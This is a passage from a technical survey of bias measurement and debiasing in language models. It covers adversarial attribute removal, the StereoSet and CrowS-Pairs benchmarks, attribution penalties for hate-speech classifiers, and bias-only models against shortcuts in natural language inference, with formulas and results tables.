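| Main task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy, no adversary | With adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversarial term removed more than half of the recoverable race information in the sentiment model, but only about a sixth of the recoverable gender information. It was also less effective on new data. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race test on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier's accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.7 per cent.

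A larger penalty weight did not reliably help. In the sentiment model, raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0 to 60.2 per cent, and at λ = 5 the model failed to learn the main task. Training against five adversaries at once worked better. It lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54.8 per cent for race and 54.1 per cent for gender, but also reduced task accuracy somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg traced part of the leak to rare words, which may strongly identify a group but appear too rarely in training for the encoder to adjust them much.

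### Shortcuts that become easier to detect

Training against shortcuts can even make them easier to recover. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether evidence supports a claim. A common shortcut in the first task is to answer yes whenever one sentence contains every word of the sentence that is supposed to follow from it. The debiasing methods they tested use a weak, bias-only model to find examples that a shortcut can solve, then make the main model's training rely less on them.

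They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the main model's representation whether a sentence pair had this word overlap. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may reach the right answer only after a lot of training, so they also measured compression. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the overlap labels without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

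On the MNLI dataset, ordinary fine-tuning gave a compression of 3.2, up from 1.9 before fine-tuning. The eight debiased models ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. All eight were also better at rejecting sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, with 53 to 75 per cent accuracy against 39 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between improvement on these hard examples and ease of extraction was positive in six, where it ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, although each correlation covers only six to eight models. Increasing the strength of one method step by step gave the same pattern, which is better evidence because the method stayed the same.

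A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect word overlap to stop treating it as proof. But debiasing does not always have this effect. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same increase for the existing methods it compared, but a decrease for a new method that works directly on the representations.

### When a model uses the information

Nothing so far shows that a model uses the information a probe recovers. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, one for sentiment and one for gender, and the task classifier uses only the first. A probe will recover gender perfectly, but changing the gender will never change the prediction. Elazar and Goldberg proved that, in their balanced setting, an attribute that no classifier can recover leads to equal treatment by several standard definitions. Removing the information is sufficient for equal treatment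 in that setting, but it is not necessary. Mendelson and Belinkov found models in which a shortcut became easier to detect but performance on hard examples did not change.

To show that a model uses an attribute such as gender, researchers have to change that attribute alone and see whether the output changes. They can change it in the input, for example by replacing the name on a job application, or in the model's internal representation. Changing the representation is hard where gender and topic overlap, because altering one may also alter the other.

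Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight current language models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for a given Chilean surname. Surnames associated with the elite received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones, depending on the model. The same models then scored candidates for jobs, fellowships, academic places and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the surname changed scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to judge. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association between surnames and status, was among the five with a negligible effect.

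This supports the reply that encoded information need not affect decisions, but it concerns social class, and none of the models had gone through a debiasing experiment. The profiles also contained clear evidence about each candidate, so stereotypes had little chance to affect the decisions.

A reassuring result on one task may not carry over to another, either. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave four models descriptions of a person's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. When the models answered exam questions in the role of such a person, only 5 of 720 comparisons between descriptions showed a significant difference in accuracy. When a user with one of these descriptions asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference in the suggested salary, which was often substantially lower for women. In a third task,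 the models graded answers, and where their grading differed significantly by sex, they were more likely to accept an answer from a woman, even when it was wrong.

Recoverable information also matters for systems that have not been built yet. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier later trained on debiased embeddings would learn from the remaining associations to favour men.

### Embedding scores and task errors

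Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with task errors to test whether a debiasing method that thoroughly rearranges the embeddings also changes errors on a task. They left out methods that remove a gender direction because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected those methods to lower WEAT without affecting the tasks.

They used two other methods. One removed up to 5 per cent of the training text to change how often stereotyped combinations occurred. The other altered embeddings that were already trained, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper". They then trained a task system on the altered embeddings, which they kept fixed so that the system could not relearn the associations.

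The clearest relationship was in coreference, where the test sentences and WEAT both use words about careers. With word2vec, an algorithm that learns one embedding per word, lower WEAT scores went with smaller gaps in precision and recall between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. With fastText, which builds each embedding partly from fragments of the word, there was no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap shrank along with WEAT when the researchers moved the embeddings, but tended to grow as WEAT fell when they changed the text. Pooling the results from the two methods hid both trends.

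Changing only the embedding algorithm could reverse the direction of the bias. In English hate speech detection, before any debiasing, fastText embeddings gave precision 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while word2vec embeddings gave precision 4 points lower.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* does not test a penalty in the loss, so it bears on the 2019 penalties only indirectly. Even a perfect WEAT score of zero would not guarantee equal errors. In coreference, where the paper found a closer relationship between WEAT scores and errors, embeddings with that score would still leave a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

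### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs work

Two collections of crowdsourced test sentences from 2020 became common measures of bias in pre-trained language models. Both measure how often a model prefers a stereotype, and the ideal score is 50 per cent.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, offer three ways to complete a text. After "Girls tend to be more", for example, the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. A combined score,

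icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss)/50

is 100 for an ideal model, 50 for one that chooses at random, and 0 for one that always prefers the stereotype.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, use 1,508 pairs of sentences that are meant to differ only in the group they describe, such as people who live in trailer parks and people who live in mansions. Comparing the probabilities of the group words themselves would favour whichever was more common in the training text. CrowS-Pairs instead hides each of the shared words in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives them:

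score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S)

where the uᵢ are the shared words. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items do the reverse and compare the probabilities of the words that differ, so a model may choose "soft" over "determined" partly because of how common each word is.

Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers check samples from both datasets and judged 80 per cent of their own items valid, compared with 62 per cent for StereoSet. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) were more critical of both datasets. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, they found that the items often leave unclear what stereotype is at issue, what harm it does, or why one sentence is the right contrast for the other.

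Even some of the examples that Nangia and colleagues chose to print are flawed. One pair sets people from "the Middle East" against people from "the Canada", so a model could favour the stereotype because the other sentence is ungrammatical. Another contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", who are not opposites. A penalty could therefore change the score on such items without changing any stereotype, or leave the score unchanged despite removing one.

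### Five methods on three benchmarks

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five debiasing methods on both datasets and on SEAT, which applies WEAT to whole sentences. None of the five adds a penalty term to the loss:

- Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text with gendered words swapped.
- Dropout trains it further while switching off more of the network at random.
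- INLP repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender and removes the directions it uses.
- SentenceDebias removes a gender direction from sentence representations.
- Self-Debias leaves the model as it is and lowers the probability of words that it would favour if asked for biased text.

The table gives their gender results for BERT and GPT-2. The ideal SEAT score is zero. The BERT perplexities are approximate and not comparable with those for GPT-2.

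| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 |
| Augmentation | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.20 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.34 |
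| Dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.37 |
| INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.53 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.49 |
| Self-Debias | – | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.91 |

Augmentation makes BERT look less biased on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but more biased on SEAT. For GPT-2, every method that can be tested with SEAT raises the SEAT score, although the original model showed no significant bias on that test. Meade and colleagues concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest method because it improved the stereotype scores on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs throughout their main results. But Self-Debias cannot be tested with SEAT because it does not change the model's representations.

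Many of the differences are also small. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender items, so GPT-2's fall from 56.87 to 56.11 under two of the methods is a change of two sentence pairs. Meade and colleagues also scored CrowS-Pairs differently from its creators, by comparing the words that differ within each pair, which reintroduces the problem of word frequency.

### Why 50 per cent is ambiguous

A fair model should score near 50 per cent on these tests, but so should a model that has lost its grasp of language and chooses at random. If damage makes a model answer a share d of the items at random, a stereotype score of s becomes

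(1 − d)s + 50d

which approaches 50 as d grows. The score also ignores how strong each preference is, so a model with intense stereotypes on half the items and equally intense anti-stereotypes on the rest would score a perfect 50.

The GPT-2 model with SentenceDebias has the lowest StereoSet score in the table, and its perplexity more than doubled. Random answers would explain roughly a sixth of the improvement in its StereoSet score, from 62.65 to 56.05. Its language modelling score fell from 91 to 87, which corresponds to random answers on about 9 per cent of the items. By the formula, explaining the entire improvement would take random answers on 52 per cent of the items, which would have cut the language modelling score to about 70.

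This does not show how much of the improvement was genuine. Rejecting "fish" is much easier than weighing "soft" against "determined", so a damaged model may still be able to do it after losing the finer ability. The combined score can miss this damage too. Applied to these figures, the icat formula gives about 68 before debiasing and 77 after it, although the model had become much worse at predicting text. A penalised model therefore needs a perplexity test as well as a bias score. Meade and colleagues warn that even with unchanged perplexity, a score of 50 per cent does not show that a model is unbiased, because these benchmarks can only detect the biases they test for.

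### A smaller gap on one score and a larger gap on another

Islam found in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) that optimising one measure can make another worse. The study rewrites finished text instead of training a model with a penalty, so it illustrates the general risk of optimising a single score but does not test the 2019 methods.

Islam took 660 pairs of messages about climate change that language models had written in response to otherwise identical requests, one for a male audience and one for a female audience. The rewriting of these messages targeted the gap within each pair on a Persuasion Bias Index, which a program calculates from words that signal agency, certainty and command. As a separate measure, language models rated how much the two messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

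Simple word substitutions cut the average gap in the index from 0.727 to 0.309, but the difference between the messages, as rated by two independent models, rose by 0.053 and 0.063. Two versions of rewriting by a language model produced the same pattern, as did all three methods on messages written for different age groups. The measures conflict even though they overlap, since both include certainty, and command is close to directive force.

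Choosing edits by the ratings worked somewhat better. When Islam accepted a rewrite only if one model's ratings of the pair improved, the independent models also tended to show smaller differences, but only by about 0.01 to 0.03 points on average. Readers probably wouldn't notice changes in either direction. In a small trial, one human annotator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.35 with the models' ratings.

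## From 2019: penalties on the weight of identity words

Classifiers that detect toxic comments or hate speech often flag harmless sentences because they contain a word such as "Muslim" or "gay". Liu and Avci (2019) report in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* that a small network trained on Wikipedia discussion pages gave "I am gay" a 91.5 per cent probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5 per cent. These false alarms are errors on the task itself, so researchers can judge a penalty by how many it prevents as well as by a bias score.

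Identity words are shortcuts because they occur in abusive comments often enough that their presence alone predicts abuse. The way researchers gather data can strengthen this link. Hate speech is rare, so they often search for it by keyword or collect it from forums where it is common. Deleting identity words would remove the shortcut, but also the information about who a hateful comment attacks. Since 2019 researchers have instead tried to limit how much these words influence a model's predictions, an approach called explanation regularisation.

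### A target for each word's attribution

An attribution is a number that estimates how much a word contributed to a prediction. Liu and Avci used a method called integrated gradients. Let f be the predicted probability of toxicity, x the embeddings of the comment and x′ an uninformative input. The attribution of coordinate i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ du

and a word's attribution is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. The method moves from x′ to x in small steps and adds up the gradient on the way. The gradient at x alone can mislead, because at a predicted probability of 0.99 the usual output function is nearly flat and every word seems unimportant. Along the whole path, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

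The penalised loss is

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where i now runs over words and tᵢ is the attribution the engineer wants. Liu and Avci set it to 0 for identity words and left all other words free. They chose a λ of one million, which turns the penalty into something close to a ban: an attribution of only 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000, and the two example sentences ended up at 14.1 and 14.4 per cent.

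To measure bias, they filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity words. The false-positive gap is Σ_z |FPR_z − FPR|, where FPR_z is the share of harmless sentences with identity word z that the classifier flags, and FPR is the share over all harmless sentences. The false-negative gap is the same sum computed with the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

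| Model | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity words | False-positive gap, templates | False-negative gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.728 | 0.692 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| One token for all identity words | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The fall from 2.77 to 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because a model can close the gap on the templates just by ignoring identity words, which is what the penalty trains it to do. Replacing every identity word with the same token gives a gap of exactly zero, since "I am gay" and "I am straight" become the same sentence. Better evidence for the penalty is that the penalised model kept its F1 on real comments, while the token method's F1 fell a lot.

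On real comments that mention an identity, the benefit was small. False positives fell from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent of these comments, and false negatives rose from 5.7 to 5.8 per cent. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity word when someone uses it as an insult.

The same formula can also make a model rely more on chosen words. With a target of 1 for known toxic words, the classifier did much better than the ordinary one when training data was limited to 1 or 5 per cent of the full set. The advantage faded with more data because the ordinary model learned to use those words by itself.

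### Masking a word and measuring the change

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied the idea to BERT with an attribution that comes from hiding words. Let s(x) be the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Occlusion replaces word w with blank padding and records the change:

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x without w)

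Suppose masking "Muslim" in a post moves the score from 1.8 to 0.3. Then φ is 1.5, and the predicted probability of hate drops from 86 to 57 per cent. The training loss is

L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the words in the post that are on a list of group names. This one word adds 0.225 to the loss at α = 0.1 and 2.25 at α = 1.

The model can shrink φ by lowering the first score or raising the second, and the better option depends on the label. If the post is harmless, a lower score also reduces the task loss, so the 1.8 comes down. If the post is hateful, it is better to raise the 0.3, which requires the model to detect signs of hatred in the rest of the post.

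Simple occlusion cannot separate what a word contributes by itself from what it contributes in combination with its neighbours. Sampling and occlusion deals with this by having a language model write alternative neighbours, masking the word in each version and averaging the changes:

φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

Suppose that masking "Muslim" changes the score by 1.5 with its actual neighbours, but by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 with three sampled sets. The three sampled changes average 0.2, so at α = 1 the penalty is only 0.04. The model can therefore still react strongly to the word in one phrase, provided that the word does not raise the score in general. A model that never receives the word cannot react to it at all. The penalty with simple occlusion is stricter than the sampled version but less strict than removing the word, because it discourages any effect of the word in each training post,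 whatever its neighbours.

### Hate-speech forums and news articles

Kennedy and colleagues trained one set of models on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and another on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They took 25 group names from the words that most influenced a linear classifier trained on Gab, and used 10 of them for Stormfront.

They then ran the Gab models on 12,500 *New York Times* documents containing these words, and the Stormfront models on 5,000. They assumed that none of the documents was hate speech, so "news accuracy" is the share that a model does not flag. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

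| Method | F1, Gab | News accuracy, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

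At α = 1, the number of news documents that the Gab model wrongly flagged fell from about 2,800 to about 1,240, while F1 on Gab fell by 1.2 points. News accuracy on its own is weak evidence, since a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100 per cent. Removing the group names worked almost as well on the news as the penalty, but on Gab the penalised model found 69 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 60 per cent for the model without group names.

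This is an out-of-distribution test, because news articles differ greatly from Gab posts. But Kennedy and colleagues selected the articles with the same word list they used in the penalty, so the test doesn't cover new identity words.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments with the original code and got mixed results. The Stormfront model's news accuracy fell from 91.9 per cent without a penalty to 90.9 per cent with sampling and occlusion at α = 1, where the original study had found a rise of three points. The drop is well within the spread between runs, so the penalty probably made no difference. On Gab they tested sampling and occlusion only at α = 0.1, so they did not check the large improvement the original study found at α = 1. Sampling and occlusion raised news accuracy on Gab from 70.5 to 74.6 per cent, a slightly smaller gain than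 in the original, while simple occlusion raised it to 90.2 per cent.

They also trained new models on a set of tweets, where sampling and occlusion raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4. The largest F1 gain in the original study was under two points, so this one needs confirmation. It also came from training models on the new data, not from testing an already penalised model on it. Other researchers have since used explanation regularisation before a second round of fine-tuning.

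### Spreading attention without a word list

A word list can only cover the words that somebody thought of. Attanasio and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, dispensed with the list and penalised a model for concentrating on a few words of any kind. BERT updates its representation of each word with a weighted average of information from the whole text. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. Their entropy is

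H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention on word j. For four words with equal attention, H is 1.39. If one word receives 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.17. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package of fairness methods, gives the penalty as

R = −Σ_l H_l

where H_l is the entropy in layer l of the network. Adding λR to the loss therefore rewards the model for spreading its attention.

Attanasio and colleagues report that BERT with this term matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on three hate-speech datasets in English and Italian. They measured bias on template sentences, which have the weakness described above. On the Italian data, the bias scores stayed near chance.

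The penalty also does not distinguish identity words from slurs, so it discourages the model from concentrating attention on either, even where a slur is good evidence of abuse. Low attention does not guarantee low influence, so a model could spread its attention evenly and still depend on one word. The model multiplies each word's attention by a vector of information about that word, so a word with attention 0.1 and a vector of length 10 contributes as much as one with attention 0.5 and a vector of length 2.

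### Training on human highlights

Another version of explanation regularisation asks annotators to highlight the words that justify each label, then penalises the distance between the highlights and the model's attributions. One common distance is the mean absolute error,

R = (1/n) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where n is the number of words, r̂ᵢ is the attribution of word i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other.

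In *ER-TEST* (2022), Joshi, Chan and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly evaluated such penalties on new samples from the training source, and they assembled three other kinds of test. Unseen-dataset tests use another dataset for the same task, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews. Contrast sets contain real examples with small edits that change the meaning, and a model scores only if it gets the original and every edited version right. Functional tests use artificial sentences to check particular abilities, such as handling negation or typos.

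They trained BigBird, a BERT-like model that accepts long texts, three times in each setting. The table shows results with the mean absolute error and two kinds of attribution. One multiplies each input by its gradient, and the other uses the attention in the last layer. The inference task is to judge how one sentence bears on another.

| Test | No penalty | Gradient attribution | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
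| Short film reviews, same source | 94.2 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Film-review contrast set | 73.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Inference, same source | 76.2 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Inference, unseen dataset | 46.2 | 52.4 | 50.3 |
| Inference contrast set | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.0 |

The penalties hardly changed accuracy on film reviews from the training source, so a test only on fresh samples from that source would have missed the improvement on other reviews. On the inference contrast set, there was almost no improvement. In the functional tests, attention gave mixed results, gradient attribution lowered the average failure rate, and attributions from a separately trained component raised it. With that component and one distance measure, accuracy on long film reviews also fell to 74.7 per cent.

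Some of the gains may be due to chance. Without a penalty, accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs, so one poor run could account for much of the difference. Joshi and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling new examples. They estimate that 30 minutes is enough to highlight 16 examples and 24 hours is enough to label 615. Highlights on 16 of 1,000 training examples could hardly teach a model that much about sentiment, so variation between runs is a more likely explanation.

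### A wider gap between groups

The study's most relevant results on identity words are in an appendix. Joshi and colleagues trained models on Stormfront to ignore listed group names, then measured the false-positive gap on Stormfront, Gab and a set of tweets called HatEval.

| Penalty | Stormfront | HatEval | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Mean squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
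| Mean absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Huber loss (a mix of the two) | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Four of the five penalties widened the gap on all three datasets, a poor result for penalties meant to reduce it. The evidence is weaker than fifteen separate comparisons would be, because all five penalties were compared with the same three unpenalised runs, which may have come out unusually fair.

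The targets for the other words may explain this. Liu and Avci, like Kennedy and colleagues, penalised only the identity words. Joshi and colleagues set a target of 0 for group names and 1 for every other word, so the first four penalties push "the" and "of" towards 1 along with the insults. Order loss only requires the other words to score higher than the group names, which is much closer to the earlier approach. It was the only penalty to improve accuracy significantly on Gab, from 89.4 to 92.8 per cent.

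### Whether the model uses different words

An attribution only estimates what a model uses, and a penalty may change the estimate without changing what the model uses. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by penalising one attribution and then examining the model with others. They used the same type of model, the same film-review training data and the mean absolute error, but trained each model 15 times.

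Their match score measures how well an attribution ranks highlighted words above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 50. DecompX, which they never penalised, traces each word's contribution through every layer of the network. The F1 column is for long film reviews.

| Training | Match, last-layer attention | Match, DecompX | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
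| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Penalty on gradient attribution | 44.6 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Strict limit on attention across all layers | 63.2 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
| Strict limit on gradient attribution | 63.9 | 61.3 | 75.8 |

The attention penalty more than doubled the match for attention but did not change the DecompX match. A check of each layer showed that this was because only the last one had changed. The lower layers have already mixed information between words by then, so the last layer can attend to the "right" positions while the model still uses the same words as before.

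To force a real change, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with a hard limit,

minimise L_task subject to R ≤ b

with b close to the lowest value that R can reach. When they applied the limit to attributions that cover the whole network, the other attributions also moved towards the human highlights, but classification got worse on every dataset they tried. The models that relied most on the words people highlighted were therefore the least accurate, which undermines the usual explanation of why the penalty helps on new data.

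The remaining benefit was modest and came largely from avoiding occasional bad runs. On long film reviews, Joshi and colleagues had found a gain of 5.7 points from gradient attribution with three runs, while Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of 0.1 points with 15 runs. The experiments by Ferreira and colleagues cover only sentiment and one type of model, and DecompX is itself an estimate, but their figures are more reliable on this comparison.

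Kennedy and colleagues' penalty is less exposed to this problem, because masking a word changes the input to the whole network and φ measures the effect on the output, including any effect that arises in the lower layers. The model could still come to rely on related words that are not on the list, like the toy model that shifted its weight to an unpenalised feature. Their word rankings suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. "Mosques" and "Muhammad" were not on the list, yet after training with the penalty they fell by 260 and 635 places in the ranking of words that most indicated hate. "Poisoned" and "blamed" rose, which is desirable, but so did "alive" and "stayed", which look more like new chance correlations in the data than signs of hatred.

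### Newer penalties and newer classifiers

Recent loss penalties for hate speech detection still mostly use human highlights and small models. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, penalised the squared distance between human highlights and the attention in a single part of BERT. Overlap with the highlights rose from 0.130 to 0.539, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.682.

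Their fairness scores measure how reliably a model ranks toxic posts above harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1. On the test for false alarms, where only the harmless posts mentioned an identity group, the score rose from 0.709 to 0.718. When only the toxic posts mentioned a group, it rose from 0.757 to 0.835. When both did, it fell from 0.762 to 0.714. An older attention penalty in the same comparison did better on the first and last tests, at 0.745 and 0.807. Its attention matched the human highlights no better than plain BERT's, so a closer match to the highlights is evidently a poor guide to fairness.

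The small change in false alarms is understandable, since the penalty applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful and so doesn't directly correct the model on harmless posts that mention a group. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) likewise applies its penalty, Σᵢ rᵢ log(rᵢ/eᵢ), only to posts labelled as detrimental. Here rᵢ and eᵢ are the human and model scores for word i.

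Identity words still cause false positives in some commercial moderation services. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found "gay", "Hindu" and "disabled" among the words that contributed most to these errors.

The cause may be different in large language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6 per cent for other groups. But 8 of the 13 errors involved slurs reclaimed by the group, a category that the test included only for some groups. When the researchers changed only the identity and kept the rest of the wording the same, the differences in false alarms shrank towards zero. Another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, regardless of the group concerned.

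The study did not test a penalty, but reducing the weight of "Black" or "gay" would do little about these false alarms, because they come from misreading how a speaker uses offensive words. Differences in missed hate speech did persist when only the identity changed, so a penalty on identity words might help more there, although researchers designed these penalties to prevent false alarms.

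## From 2019: penalties against shortcuts in sentence-pair tasks

A penalty on listed words can work only if the shortcut consists of particular words. In tasks that compare two sentences, the shortcut may instead be a relation between them, such as how many words they share, which no word list can capture. The debiasing methods that Mendelson and Belinkov probed address such shortcuts by using a bias-only model's predictions to change the main model's loss.

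### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

Natural language inference means judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the example of the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room", which contradict each other. A model can label this pair correctly without using the premise, because in common training sets a hypothesis containing "no", "not" or "nobody" is usually a contradiction.

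Word overlap is a shortcut that involves both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, note that "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", although the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Such cases are rare in MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 pairs. Among examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 that fitted the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

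They generated a test set of 30,000 pairs, called HANS, to expose the problem. The premise always contains all the words of the hypothesis, but only half of the pairs are entailments. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap gets only that half right and scores 50 per cent. All four models they trained on MNLI came close to this pattern. BERT never rejected a pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, but they did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes had a different cause.

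### The bias-only model

A bias-only model receives only the features that make up the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it the hypothesis without the premise to capture clues in the hypothesis. For word overlap, they gave it a few measurements, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and what share of the premise's words also occur in the hypothesis. If this model confidently predicts the right label, the shortcut is enough to solve the example, so a correct answer from the main model is little evidence that it has learned the task.

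The two models train together, but the bias-only model's loss does not change the main model's parameters, since that would teach the main model the shortcut. After training, engineers discard the bias-only model. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) extends the approach to several shortcuts by combining several bias-only models and keeping them fixed while the main model learns.

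### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

Let b_k be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, p_k the main model's probability, and y the right label. Product of experts multiplies the two predictions, rescales the results to add up to 1, and applies cross-entropy to the combination:

q_k = b_k p_k / Σ_j b_j p_j

L = −log q_y

Debiased focal loss instead gives each example a weight:

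L = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

When γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and a larger γ gives shortcut examples less weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2.

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, while the bias-only model gives 0.9 to the right label and 0.05 to each of the others. The training signal is the size of the gradient with respect to the main model's raw score for the right label. For cross-entropy it is 1 − p_y, or 0.67. For product of experts it is 1 − q_y, which is 0.10 because q_y is 0.9. Debiased focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy signal by 0.1², which leaves less than 0.01. The table adds two cases, one in which the bias-only model also gives each label 1/3 and one in which it gives 0.9 to a wrong label.

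| Loss | Bias-only model right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

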